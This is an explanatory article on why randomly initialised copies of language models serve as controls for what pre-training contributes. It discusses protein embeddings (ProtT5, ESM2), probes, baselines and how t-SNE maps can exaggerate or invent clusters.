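# Untrained models as a control for what language models learn in pre-training

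## What an untrained model controls for

A language model turns its input, such as a sentence, a protein or a stretch of DNA, into embeddings. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents one unit of the input or a whole sequence. Researchers often plot embeddings, or fit small classifiers to them, and find that sentences with the same sentiment or proteins with the same function lie close together. They usually credit this to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict missing or upcoming units in a very large unlabelled corpus. They can check this by comparing the model with an untrained one, which has the same architecture but random weights. If the untrained model's embeddings group just as well, pre-training is not needed to explain the groups.

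Across text, proteins, DNA and brain recordings, untrained models reproduce much of the structure that researchers have credited to pre-training, largely because they pass on structure already in the input. Pre-training accounts only for the difference between the trained and untrained models, which is large for some properties, small for others and absent in some published cases.

### A coloured map

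*SETH predicts nuances of residue disorder from protein embeddings* (Ilzhöfer, Heinzinger and Rost, 2022) is a typical example. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. Some stretches of the chain, which biologists call disordered, never settle into a fixed shape. Ilzhöfer et al. ran 117 proteins through ProtT5, a protein language model, which produced a vector of 1,024 numbers for each of 13,069 amino acids. They mapped these vectors with t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours close, and coloured ordered positions red and disordered ones blue. Within each cluster, the red points tended towards the centre. They concluded that the embeddings "already captured some aspects of disorder", although ProtT5 had never received a label for disorder.

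When the same map is coloured by amino acid, its 20 main clusters correspond to the 20 amino acids. The model receives the identity of each amino acid as input, so learning isn't needed to explain these clusters, which are the map's most striking feature. The fainter red and blue pattern is harder to judge. It may reflect something that ProtT5 learned, or it may arise because each vector carries some trace of the neighbouring amino acids, which could also happen in a network with random weights. A second map, made from an untrained ProtT5, would help to distinguish these explanations.

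Many papers rely on maps of this kind. *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction* (2023) lists 45 articles that use t-SNE or a similar method to verify that a network extracts the right features. The paper also tests this practice on four networks that classify handwritten digits. Three had an accuracy above 90%, and the fourth had about 70%. Colleagues who looked at the maps picked out the weak network about half the time. Guessing would succeed one time in four, so the maps carried some information, but not enough to verify that a network extracts the right features.

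### Terms

A model processes a sequence as tokens, which are words or parts of words in text and single amino acids in ProtT5. It first looks up a vector for each token in a table. This vector, the token embedding, is the same wherever the token occurs. The network's layers then mix in information from the rest of the sequence to produce a contextual embedding, which differs between two occurrences of the same amino acid in different surroundings. To get one vector for the whole sequence, researchers usually average the contextual embeddings of all its tokens into a pooled embedding.

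An untrained model is a network whose weights still have the random values they were given before pre-training. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, for instance, drew every weight uniformly from between -0.1 and 0.1. Pre-training then changes the weights as the network learns a task. Elnaggar, Heinzinger and colleagues (2020), in *ProtTrans*, pre-trained ProtT5 by corrupting 15% of the amino acids in each sequence and having the network reconstruct them, first on a database of about 2.1 billion proteins and then on one of 45 million.

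A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the embeddings of a frozen model, meaning one whose weights no longer change. Since only the probe learns, its accuracy measures how easily a classifier can recover the property from the embeddings, but not how the property got there.

### Where structure can come from

Structure in a map or a probe score has four possible sources: the input data, the architecture, the measuring method and learning.

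Most obviously, an untrained model controls for information already present in the input. A review that contains "wonderful" differs from one that contains "dreadful" before any network has processed either. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) applies one procedure for finding interpretable features to three trained language models and to copies with random weights, and scores the results on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Qwen 3.5-4B scores 0.80 when trained and 0.61 with random weights, Gemma 3-4B scores 0.76 and 0.60, and Mistral 7B scores 0.84 and 0.68. The paper attributes the random copies' above-chance scores to similarities among the input embeddings, which persist through random layers. It used a single random seed, so the figures are approximate.

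A network's architecture shapes its output whatever its weights. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) built sentence vectors from pretrained word embeddings with several untrained encoders. One probing task was to detect whether two adjacent words had been swapped. An encoder that multiplies each word vector by a random matrix and pools the results has no access to word order, and it scored 49.8%, about chance. A random recurrent network, which processes the words in sequence, scored 62.9%, so an encoder can beat chance on this task without learning anything itself. Of two trained encoders, InferSent, which learned from labelled sentence pairs, scored lower than the random network, at 57.3%, and SkipThought scored higher, at 69.4%.

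The measuring method can also produce a finding by itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "significant" brain activity with a standard analysis. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number. The paper reproduces this error with BERT, a language model, after fully randomising its weights. For 300 sentences from film reviews, it correlates the main directions of variation in every layer with the sentiment of the sentence. Several correlations pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05. A standard correction would remove these, but other artefacts are harder to remove. A probe with enough training data can memorise, and t-SNE can exaggerate weak groupings.

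An untrained model is tested with the same sequences, division into tokens, layers, pooling, map settings or probe, and labels as the trained one, and only the weights differ. The untrained model can therefore show any effect that the data, architecture and method can produce together without training, so a higher score for the trained model points to learning. Elnaggar and colleagues drew a map from a ProtT5 model with random weights to rule out chance patterns from squeezing many dimensions into two, as well as the "inductive bias" of neural networks, meaning the tendencies that an architecture has before it learns anything.

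The difference in scores is a net effect, however. When Zhang and Bowman used probes to identify a neighbouring word from a network's internal state, the untrained network did better than every trained one. Training evidently discards some information about the input while adding other kinds. The sources of a trained model's score therefore don't simply add up, and the untrained score is not the exact share that came from the input.

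### How it differs from other baselines

Most papers do compare their results with something. The common baselines each hold less constant than an untrained model does.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What a higher score for the trained model rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the commonest class | The frequencies of the labels | That unequal class sizes explain the score |
| Shuffled labels | The trained embeddings and the method | That the method would fit any labels equally well |
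| Vectors of random noise | The number of dimensions and the method | That the size of the vectors explains the score |
| Token identities alone | Which token stands at each position | That the token itself gives the property away |
| Untrained model | The input, the architecture and the method | That these three together explain the score |

Shuffling the labels breaks the property's link to both the embeddings and the raw input. If the vocabulary of film reviews reveals their sentiment, a classifier trained on the embeddings will score higher with real labels than with shuffled ones, whether or not the network itself was trained. Always guessing the most common class has the same weakness as a baseline, because it ignores the input.

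*The Dead Salmons* shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It reports results for probes trained on each layer of pre-trained BERT and on 100 copies of BERT with fresh random weights. When the probes classified the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences, every pre-trained layer did much better than random guessing, but none differed significantly from the random copies. The lead over the random copies grew in the later layers, so a larger sample might show a significant difference. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the token embeddings and remains after passing through random layers.

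Another experiment in the paper, on the latitude and longitude of places, used random copies of Pythia-160m, a small language model. These copies kept the trained token embeddings and had random weights everywhere else. The token embeddings of a place's name alone explained about 45% of the variance in its coordinates, and the figure was still about 38% after the random layers. By the end of the trained layers, it was clearly higher. Because the token embeddings came from pre-training, this control isolates what the layers learned from what the embeddings learned. The result therefore depends on which weights researchers choose to randomise.

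Ilzhöfer and colleagues used two of the weaker baselines when they moved from the map to prediction. Simple regressions on the embeddings of five protein models predicted disorder better than regressions on amino acid identity alone or on random noise. This is better evidence than the coloured map, but neither baseline includes information about neighbouring amino acids. An untrained ProtT5 would mix that information into every vector, so part of the advantage may still come from the architecture.

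### What to compare

The distance between the trained and untrained vectors for the same protein means very little, because the coordinate axes of two separately initialised networks have no relation to each other. Ilzhöfer and colleagues found that dimension 295 of ProtT5's 1,024 dimensions correlated with measured order and disorder at 0.61, almost as well as a regression on all of them (0.69). Dimension 295 of a randomly initialised ProtT5 would have no special connection with disorder, and if the same information were present, it could lie in any direction.

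A little algebra makes the point general. Let Q be a rotation and apply it to every embedding in a set. All the individual numbers change, but for any two embeddings x and y

|Qx − Qy| = |x − y|,

so every distance, and with it every cluster, stays as it was. A linear probe with weights w does equally well after the rotation, since (Qw)·(Qx) = w·x. Two sets of embeddings can therefore contain identical structure and still disagree in every coordinate.

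The sound procedure is to measure, separately for each model, how strongly its embeddings relate to a fixed set of labels, and then to compare the two scores. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a small example with images of cats and cars. An image network reduces each image to 16 numbers, t-SNE maps the results, and the score is how often a point's nearest neighbour on the map belongs to the same class. The score is 78% for the trained network and about 62% for the untrained one. The trained network learned from labelled images, so the gap shows the effect of supervised training. The untrained network's score is well above the 50% expected from two equally large, thoroughly mixed classes, although the textbook describes its map as having "no visible structure".

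The same caution applies to *SESNet*, a protein-engineering study that did draw a map from its untrained network. That map showed no boundary between mutants that work better than the natural protein and mutants that work worse, whereas the trained network separated them clearly. Including the untrained map was good practice, but someone comparing maps by eye can miss a weak signal as easily as they can imagine one. Scoring the separation in each map would have shown how much of it came from training.

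### From shortcut to control

Researchers first used random weights to save effort. Wieting and Kiela trace the idea to perceptrons from 1961 with a fixed random first layer. Reservoir computing later applied it to sequences by running the input through a fixed random recurrent network, the "reservoir", so that only a simple read-out on top is trained. Echo state networks, which Herbert Jaeger introduced in 2001, are the best-known form. In computer vision, Jarrett and colleagues in 2009 and Saxe and colleagues in 2011 showed that convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, yield useful features even when the filters are random.

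Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht remarked that, depending on one's mood, good results from their random features could show the power of randomness or suggest that "that problem was trivial. Even random features cracked it." Untrained models serve as a control for the second possibility. In 2018 Conneau and colleagues included untrained networks in a study of sentence embeddings and found that they beat many trained ones on several probing tasks, including recovering which words a sentence contains. Wieting and Kiela then tested untrained encoders on ten standard tasks. On average, their best encoders came within 1.7 points of InferSent and finished 0.4 points ahead of SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train. The comparison somewhat favours the random encoders, since they used newer word embeddings than SkipThought did, and those embeddings were themselves pre-trained. Even so, Wieting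 and Kiela sensibly advise anyone who proposes a sentence encoder to report a randomly initialised version of it as a baseline.

Also in 2018, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, used the control to test the measuring methods themselves. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered for a network's classification. The researchers randomised a trained network's weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and redrew the maps at each stage. Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave practically the same maps however many layers were randomised. Plain gradients and GradCAM changed, as they should. Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after many layers had been randomised, although the map's signed values had lost their correlation with the original almost at once. In a separate test, the researchers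 trained networks on shuffled labels to find out whether the maps depended on the relation between images and labels.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses an edge detector, a classical image filter that involves no training, to explain why some saliency maps change little when a model's weights are randomized. In a network with a single random 3×3 filter that sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the filter positions covering that pixel give a positive response. This pattern is constant across a uniform patch and changes at an edge, so the gradient map traces edges whatever the filter is. Those edges often coincide with the object that a viewer expects to see.

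When the trained and untrained networks give the same result, either training added nothing relevant or the method failed to detect what it added. Adebayo and colleagues could conclude that the method was at fault for Guided Backpropagation, because a network that classifies photographs accurately has clearly learned something. For embeddings the choice is often less clear. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found the same problem with a popular way of breaking a model's internal activity into readable features, and they call for the routine use of randomised baselines. Developers of new methods have begun to include them. *Perturbation* (2026) presents it as an advantage that its technique finds no high-level representations in untrained language models, whereas some supervised techniques do.

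## Protein embeddings before and after training

In work from 2020 and 2021, Elnaggar and colleagues mapped the embeddings of an untrained ProtT5 because their paper's reviewers suggested it. The main figure has two rows of three t-SNE maps, the top row from ProtT5 with random weights and the bottom row from the same network after pre-training. The trained row is clearly better organised, but some of the organisation is already present in the untrained row.

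The network was the three-billion-parameter version of ProtT5. Each t-SNE map used 3,000 iterations and the same random seed. Perplexity, which sets roughly how many neighbours count for each point, was 30 for the maps of whole proteins and 5 for the map of amino acids, which has few points.

### Twenty amino acids

The first pair of maps has one point for each amino acid, coloured by biophysical properties such as charge, size and hydrophobicity (the tendency to avoid water). In the trained map, amino acids with similar chemistry lie close together. The three aromatic ones (tryptophan, phenylalanine and tyrosine) are separate from a group that the paper calls aliphatic (alanine, isoleucine, leucine, methionine and valine). The untrained map does not group them this way, and Elnaggar and colleagues concluded that it "clearly did not carry biophysical information".

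These maps use token embeddings, which in an untrained model are independent random vectors, one for each amino acid. Leucine can therefore be closer to isoleucine than to any other amino acid only by luck. The untrained map shows how t-SNE arranges 20 unrelated vectors. It can't reveal any inductive bias of the network, because the layers play no part in it.

Luck can still produce something that looks like chemistry. In a random arrangement, each of the other 19 amino acids is equally likely to be tryptophan's nearest neighbour. Two of them are aromatic, so the chance of an apparently meaningful match is

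2/19 ≈ 10.5%.

Each of the five aliphatic amino acids has four possible partners and so a chance of 4/19, or about 21%. Across both groups, the expected number of amino acids with a nearest neighbour from their own group is

3 × 2/19 + 5 × 4/19 = 26/19 ≈ 1.4.

A reader who looks for correct pairs in a random map should therefore expect to find one or two, and more if they also try other groupings, such as charge or size. A complete cluster is much less likely. For example, the probability that tryptophan's two nearest neighbours are phenylalanine and tyrosine is 2/19 × 1/18, or about 0.6%.

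The paper's supplement strengthens the case for learning with maps for six trained models. Elnaggar et al. report that all of their models captured these properties, including the split between aliphatic and aromatic amino acids. A lucky arrangement would not keep recurring in separately trained networks. The probability that tryptophan's nearest neighbour would be aromatic in all six maps by chance is (2/19)⁶, or about one in 735,000. Training could also plausibly produce this pattern because amino acids with similar chemistry can often replace each other in a protein, so learning to fill in missing amino acids would favour giving them similar vectors.

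### Whole proteins

For the other two pairs of maps, Elnaggar and colleagues took 14,323 proteins from SCOPe, a database that classifies proteins by their three-dimensional structure. They used a version in which no two sequences are more than 40% identical. This matters for the control because nearly identical sequences would probably end up close together even in an untrained network. Each point is one protein's embedding, averaged from the last layer.

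The second pair of maps is coloured by structural class. The trained models separated membrane proteins from water-soluble ones and, to some extent, helical proteins from those built from flat strands. They also separated short proteins from long ones. The untrained ProtT5 mixed the classes far more but still separated short proteins from long ones. Embeddings from random weights can still reflect length because an average over many positions varies less than an average over a few. SCOPe has a separate class for small proteins, so on this map a difference in length looks like a difference in structure.

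Protein sequences can cluster by length on a map even when no neural network is involved. *Exploring the limits of pre-trained embeddings in machine-guided protein design* (2026) applied t-SNE to one-hot encodings of designed variants of a viral protein. A one-hot encoding records only which amino acid is at each position. The resulting map had well-defined clusters, the sharpest in the study, and the sequences within each cluster had very similar lengths. Embeddings from two trained protein models did not cluster clearly by length. None of the maps clustered clearly by whether the virus was viable, which was the property of interest.

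The third pair of ProtTrans maps colours proteins by whether they come from archaea, bacteria, eukaryotes (such as animals, plants and fungi) or viruses. After training, eukaryotic and bacterial proteins formed clearer groups than archaeal and viral ones. Organisms differ in how often they use each amino acid, so the untrained embeddings may also carry some information about origin. The paper does not measure how much.

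Elnaggar and colleagues warn in the figure's caption that "the human might see some correct patterns even in the top row". They treat such patterns as misreadings because the untrained models "contained no information". That is true of the weights, which had never been fitted to a protein, but the embeddings also depend on the input. The separation by length is therefore real, although it does not come from pre-training. A tryptophan that lands beside a tyrosine, however, does so by chance. Repeating the experiment with fresh random weights would distinguish the two patterns, because the separation by length should return while the chance pair would usually disappear.

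The figure shows only one untrained network, and the comparison is made only by eye. The supplement adds maps coloured by location in the cell, membrane attachment and enzyme function, but only for trained models. It ranks these models by "visual entropy", meaning how mixed the colours look, also without calculating a score. The ranking broadly agrees with how well the models did in prediction tests, which suggests that the visual impression reflects real differences between them.

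Elnaggar et al. did not include an untrained ProtT5 in those prediction tests, where it would have been a natural control, and they gave no scores for the untrained control they did use. A small classifier assigned 81% of proteins to the correct one of ten locations in the cell using the trained ProtT5 embeddings, and 42% using those from DeepProtVec, an older method whose vectors ignore context. The gap shows that ProtT5's embeddings are more useful, but it combines the effects of pre-training with those of a much larger architecture that takes context into account.

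### Molecules and peptides

Kulczykowski and Łabędzki (2026), in *Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA*, mapped the embeddings of a network pre-trained on about 2.9 million molecules beside those of an untrained copy. The network reads each molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds, and normally also receives a list of calculated chemical properties. They set these to zero for the maps because the properties would have organised either map without any learning.

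The trained model's map had smooth gradients in molecular weight, ring count and lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat). The untrained model's map showed only a rough axis of molecular size. As with protein length, a random network's embeddings still reflect the number of atoms in the input, which correlates with molecular weight.

They then trained probes on the frozen embeddings to predict which molecules inhibit HIV. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen active molecule above a randomly chosen inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored 0.788 with the trained network's embeddings and 0.665 with the untrained network's. The untrained embeddings therefore raised the score more than half the way from chance to the trained result, even though the map of them seems to show little besides size.

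A further test measured whether the embeddings add anything to a molecular fingerprint, a standard list of the chemical fragments in a molecule. Adding the trained embedding raised the fingerprint's score from 0.805 to 0.832, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.003 to 0.054. Adding the untrained embedding lowered the score by 0.003. The fingerprint apparently already contained any information about HIV activity that the untrained network retained, but pre-training added new information.

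*ACP-DRL*, by Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), is about recognising peptides (short chains of amino acids) that attack cancer cells. Its maps are less conclusive. In those from a BERT that had not been pre-trained, the anticancer peptides overlapped considerably with the others, while two pre-trained protein models gave distinct clusters. Xu et al. judged the maps by eye, and suggest that the first network did badly because it had too many parameters for the small training set. That explanation makes sense only if they had already trained the network on labelled peptides. If so, the maps compare three networks after supervised training, and the "unpretrained" one is not an untrained model in the sense used here.

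The overlap also doesn't mean that the input lacked the relevant information. In one of the two datasets, the comparison group consists of random fragments of ordinary proteins. AntiCP 2.0, an earlier method that uses simple features such as how often each pair of adjacent amino acids occurs, classified 92.0% of that dataset correctly. The full system in *ACP-DRL* reached 94.4%. Simple features therefore work nearly as well as the full system, so the overlap probably means that the network trained badly or that the map doesn't show the signal.

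### Later protein models

*ProtModernBERT* (Martínez, Flechas Manrique and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference pre-training makes for several protein models, using much of the same test data as the ProtTrans paper. Martínez et al. fine-tuned each model, or trained it further on labelled proteins, once from its pre-trained weights and once from random weights. The table gives the results for ProtBert, which Elnaggar and colleagues had trained alongside ProtT5, and for ESM2, a newer and smaller model. The scores are macro F1, which combines precision and recall and gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. A protein's secondary structure is its local folding into helices and strands.

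| Task | Always guessing the commonest class | ProtBert, random start | ProtBert, pre-trained | ESM2, random start | ESM2, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location in the cell, 10 classes | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.578 | 0.400 | 0.661 |
| Secondary structure, 3 classes | 0.210 | 0.497 | 0.787 | 0.714 | 0.816 |
| Secondary structure, 8 classes | 0.060 | 0.178 | 0.409 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Disorder | 0.470 | 0.704 | 0.783 | 0.722 | 0.796 |

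Pre-training helped both models on all four tasks, but by very different amounts. For predicting a protein's location in the cell, it added 0.53 to ProtBert's score and 0.26 to ESM2's. Most of that difference arises because ProtBert, when started from random weights, did no better than always guessing the most common class. Martínez and colleagues suggest that ProtBert's older design, including the way it encodes position, makes the task harder to learn from scratch. ProtBert has 420 million parameters and had only 6,622 labelled proteins to learn from, so it may have failed to train. In that case, the large gap reflects the difficulty of training ProtBert more than what pre-training taught it.

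Pre-training mattered least for disorder, the property shown in the coloured map that opened the previous section. On one test set, a randomly initialised ProtModernBERT scored 0.794, higher than any pre-trained model. That set has only 20 proteins, and the paper gives no estimates of variance. On the three larger sets, pre-training improved every model's score, but always by less than 0.1.

Fine-tuning changes the network, so a model that starts from random weights can learn about disorder from the labels. These results therefore measure how much pre-training helps once labelled data are available. They don't show that untrained embeddings contain nearly as much information about disorder as trained ones. The benefit of pre-training can differ before and after fine-tuning. In the molecular study, the pre-trained network had a clear lead when frozen, but after fine-tuning on antibiotic data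 its lead, averaged over five ways of dividing the dataset, was small and not statistically significant (0.013, p = 0.095).

*GraphTFactor* (2026) uses a simpler control. The system uses a graph containing ESM-2 embeddings to predict whether a protein is a transcription factor, a protein that switches genes on or off. The researchers replaced the embeddings with a fixed random vector for each amino acid, much like the lookup table of an untrained model, and retrained the predictor. They report that the pre-trained embeddings were among the most important parts of the system. Lengthening the random vectors from 320 to 5,120 numbers didn't help, so size does not explain the advantage of the pre-trained embeddings. However, like Ilzhöfer and colleagues' amino acid baseline, these vectors leave out the surrounding sequence, which even an untrained ESM-2 would mix in.

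In *Diffusion Sequence Models for Enhanced Protein Representation and Generation*, Hallee, Rafailidis and colleagues (2025) trained probes on frozen embeddings from a range of protein models, with random noise vectors and an ESM2 network with randomised weights as controls. They expected the randomised network to beat the noise, because a random transformer still places similar sequences fairly close together. Related proteins tend to have both similar sequences and similar functions, so a probe can use this closeness to predict function. They therefore treat the untrained network's score as a measure of how well a probe can do from sequence similarity alone.

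Their main chart nevertheless uses the weaker control as its zero point. It rescales each model's score p as

(p − r) / (q − r),

where r is the score of the random vectors and q that of the best model. Suppose that random vectors score 0.2, the untrained network 0.5, some trained model 0.7 and the best model 0.8. The trained model then gets 0.83 on the chart's scale, but only 0.67 if the untrained network marks zero. The untrained network was also small, with 35 million parameters, while Hallee and colleagues' own larger model was built on an ESM2 with 650 million. A gap between those two could reflect the difference in size as well as the effect of training.

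## How t-SNE can make weak structure look strong

Most of the maps so far, including the ProtTrans maps of a trained and an untrained model, were made with t-SNE. t-SNE is good at revealing groups, but faint and pronounced groupings can produce the same map. This makes it hard to compare two models from their maps, because the question is usually how much structure each one has.

### From distances to a map

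Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, designed the method to keep neighbours together, at the expense of longer distances. It first converts the distances from each point into affinities, which work like the probabilities of picking each other point as a neighbour. If dᵢⱼ is the distance between embeddings i and j, the affinity of i for j is

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²),

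where the sum runs over every point k except i. The numerator is a bell curve of width σᵢ centred on point i, so affinity falls steeply with distance. Dividing by the sum makes each point's affinities add up to 1.

The user does not choose the widths directly, but sets a perplexity. For each point separately, t-SNE then searches for the width that gives this perplexity, which equals 2 to the power H, where

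H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

is the entropy of the point's affinities. A point that divided its affinity equally among 30 neighbours and gave the rest nothing would have a perplexity of exactly 30, so perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours that count. Typical values are 5 to 50. The search gives points in dense regions a small width and points in sparse regions a large one. For a dataset of n points, t-SNE then combines the two directions into one affinity per pair, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n.

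The positions y on the map have affinities too, but these follow a different curve:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + |yᵢ − yⱼ|²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + |yₖ − yₗ|²)⁻¹,

with the sum over all pairs of different points k and l. This curve has a heavier tail than the bell curve, which compensates for the lack of room in a plane. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be the same distance apart, but in a plane only three can. If both spaces used a bell curve, moderately distant points would crowd into the middle of the map. The heavy tail lets them move outwards. Suppose that two points should have one hundredth of the affinity of two points that coincide. On the bell curve exp(−|yᵢ − yⱼ|²), which an older version of the method used, they would need to be about 2.1 units apart. On the heavy-tailed curve, they need to be about 9.9 apart. Wide gaps are therefore partly a product of the design.

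Finally, t-SNE places the points at random near the centre of the map and moves them in small steps to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the two sets of affinities:

KL = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ).

t-SNE penalises a map heavily if close neighbours in the data end up far apart, but only lightly if distant points end up close together. A map can therefore put unrelated points side by side.

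### Clumps in random data

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, drew 500 points from a Gaussian distribution in 100 dimensions, which has no clusters. The t-SNE map seems to show dramatic clusters at perplexity 2, but at perplexity 30 the points spread out almost evenly.

The clumps arise because the points are all about equally far apart. Two points from this distribution are typically 14.1 units apart, with a standard deviation of only about 1, so no point has neighbours that are much closer than the rest. At perplexity 2, t-SNE still chooses a width that gives most of a point's affinity to about two neighbours, even if they are only slightly closer than the others, and then pulls these small sets together on the map. At perplexity 30, it spreads each point's affinity over many more neighbours, so no small set stands out. Wattenberg et al. regard the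 resulting evenly spread map as more accurate than any linear projection, because points from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie close to the surface of a sphere, with roughly equal spaces between them.

Li and Mossel (2026) prove in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that if all points are exactly equidistant, the best possible map puts them all in one spot. The same happens if the perplexity is at least the number of other points, which is why a map of 20 amino acids can't use the common setting of 30. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly equidistant, and with fixed widths the best map squeezes them into a tiny area. But when the perplexity is set to 30, the widths shrink and exaggerate the small differences in distance, so the points spread out. A map of points from a sphere in 100,000 dimensions still came out smaller than one of points from a sphere in 20 dimensions.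 A reader would miss the difference in size if the plotting software stretched each map to fill its frame.

Adjusting the widths also evens out the sizes of clusters. When Wattenberg and colleagues mapped two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, both looked about the same size. The distances between well-separated clusters on the map may also be meaningless.

### The same map from weaker clusters

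A higher perplexity prevents clumps like those in the random data. But t-SNE can also exaggerate clusters that do exist, and it can do so at any perplexity, as Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. Their proof uses a property that John Lee and Michel Verleysen had described in 2011: adding the same constant C to every squared distance has no effect on the map. Each exponential in the affinity formula becomes

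exp(−(dᵢⱼ² + C) / 2σᵢ²) = exp(−C / 2σᵢ²) × exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²).

The factor exp(−C / 2σᵢ²) is the same for every j, so it multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator and cancels. The affinities don't change, and the perplexity search finds the same widths. t-SNE then produces the same map if it starts from the same positions.

Data with these larger distances always exist, given enough dimensions. One can add a new axis for each point, place that point at √(C/2) on it, and place every other point at zero. Any two points then differ on two of the new axes, which adds C/2 + C/2 = C to their squared distance.

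The silhouette score measures how much this weakens the clusters. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own group, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The point's silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

and the score for a dataset is the average over all its points. A score near 1 means that the groups are compact compared with the gaps between them. At 0, points are no closer to their own group than to the next one, and a negative score means that they are closer to another group.

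Take two groups in which any two members are 1 unit apart, while points from different groups are 2 units apart. The silhouette score is (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5. Now add 100 to every squared distance. Distances within a group become √101 ≈ 10.05 and distances between groups √104 ≈ 10.20, so the score falls to

(10.20 − 10.05) / 10.20 ≈ 0.015.

The groups have almost disappeared by this measure, but t-SNE produces the same map as before. A larger constant would bring the score arbitrarily close to zero. Bergam and colleagues also show that data with any silhouette score between 0 and 1 can produce a perfectly clustered map, with a score of 1. The score therefore has to be calculated from the original embeddings rather than from the map.

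The effect appears in real measurements of gene activity in 2,638 blood cells, with 50 numbers per cell. Shrinking all the squared distances between cells and adding a constant to them produced an "impostor" dataset with much weaker clusters. The t-SNE map of this dataset is practically indistinguishable from that of the original cells.

The map is still partly accurate for the impostor, because adding a constant preserves the ranking of distances. In the example with two groups, each point is still closer to every member of its own group than to any member of the other, so a classifier that copied the nearest neighbour's label would make no mistakes. The map correctly shows that the groups exist, but it doesn't show the margin between them. With distances of 10.05 and 10.20, random variation of a few per cent would mix up many of the neighbours.

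### Why this matters for untrained models

The embeddings of an untrained model can be nearly equidistant. If its token embeddings are random vectors of 1,024 normally distributed numbers, the size ProtT5 uses, the distances between them vary by only about 2% around their average. Distances between contextual or pooled embeddings vary more because these embeddings retain some information about the input. Even if this information changes the distances by only a few per cent, t-SNE can turn the differences into visible groups.

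Another experiment by Bergam et al. shows how sensitive the map is to small differences. They started from 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by no more than about 1%, and got strikingly different maps depending on the change. They also prove that any map t-SNE can settle on can come from nearly equidistant data. They designed their changes deliberately, and random weights are very unlikely to reproduce a particular map by accident. But when data is nearly equidistant, a minor property of the input could determine the whole layout.

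Suppose that the dataset with a silhouette score of 0.5 came from a trained model and the one with a score of 0.015 from an untrained copy. The two maps would be identical, and a reader would conclude that pre-training had contributed nothing. This case is artificial, but something similar could happen in practice. If a random network passes on many details peculiar to each sequence, these details push all the embeddings apart by roughly the same amount, like the extra axes in the construction above. Pre-training may help mainly by suppressing such details. t-SNE would then hide much of the improvement, because adding the same constant to all the squared distances does not change the map.

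### What the proofs guarantee

There are also proofs in favour of t-SNE, which concern early exaggeration, an opening phase in which the algorithm multiplies every pᵢⱼ by a constant so that neighbours attract each other more strongly. The standard software later used a factor of 12 for the first 250 steps. In *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) show that each cluster in the data contracts exponentially fast into a small area of the map during this phase. They assume suitable settings and an affinity pᵢⱼ of at least 1/(10nm) between any two points in a cluster of m points. Their proof doesn't rule out two clusters ending up in the same place, although they consider this extremely unlikely from a random start.

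*An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) proves that t-SNE with early exaggeration also shows every cluster separately, with high probability, if the clusters are roughly spherical and well separated. A cluster is roughly spherical if, for some value b, no squared distance between its points is less than b/(1 + γ) and each point has more than half of the cluster within a squared distance of b. Two clusters are well separated if every squared distance between them is at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of their two values of b.

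These conditions allow clusters that are weak by the silhouette measure. Gaussian clusters in d dimensions meet them if their centres are about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, even though each cluster has a radius of about √d. With 1,024 dimensions, the centres would be about 5.7 apart and the radius would be 32. The average squared distance would be 2,048 within a cluster and 2,080 between clusters, which gives a silhouette score of about 0.008. The guarantee and the criticism by Bergam and colleagues thus largely describe the same behaviour, in which t-SNE finds a faint but consistent grouping and displays it clearly. This is useful for exploring data, because random noise in many dimensions adds about the same amount to every squared distance and t-SNE can filter it out, but it is a drawback when measuring how much pre-training contributed.

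The proofs also assume that the data have clusters and show that the map will display them, but a reader of a map has to infer from it whether the data have clusters. The random Gaussian shows that a map can have clusters when the data have none, and the added constant shows that clear clusters on a map may be very weak in the data.

Li and Mossel point out that the guarantees apply to the map at the end of early exaggeration, mostly with non-standard settings, and that the final map can look quite different. They tested t-SNE on 1,000 points from two opposite caps of a sphere in 20 dimensions. The final map separated the caps correctly, but the arrangement of points within each cap bore almost no relation to their original positions. In Ilzhöfer and colleagues' map of disorder, the pattern of interest lay inside the clusters, so if a map from an untrained ProtT5 lacked that pattern, the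 embeddings might still contain it.

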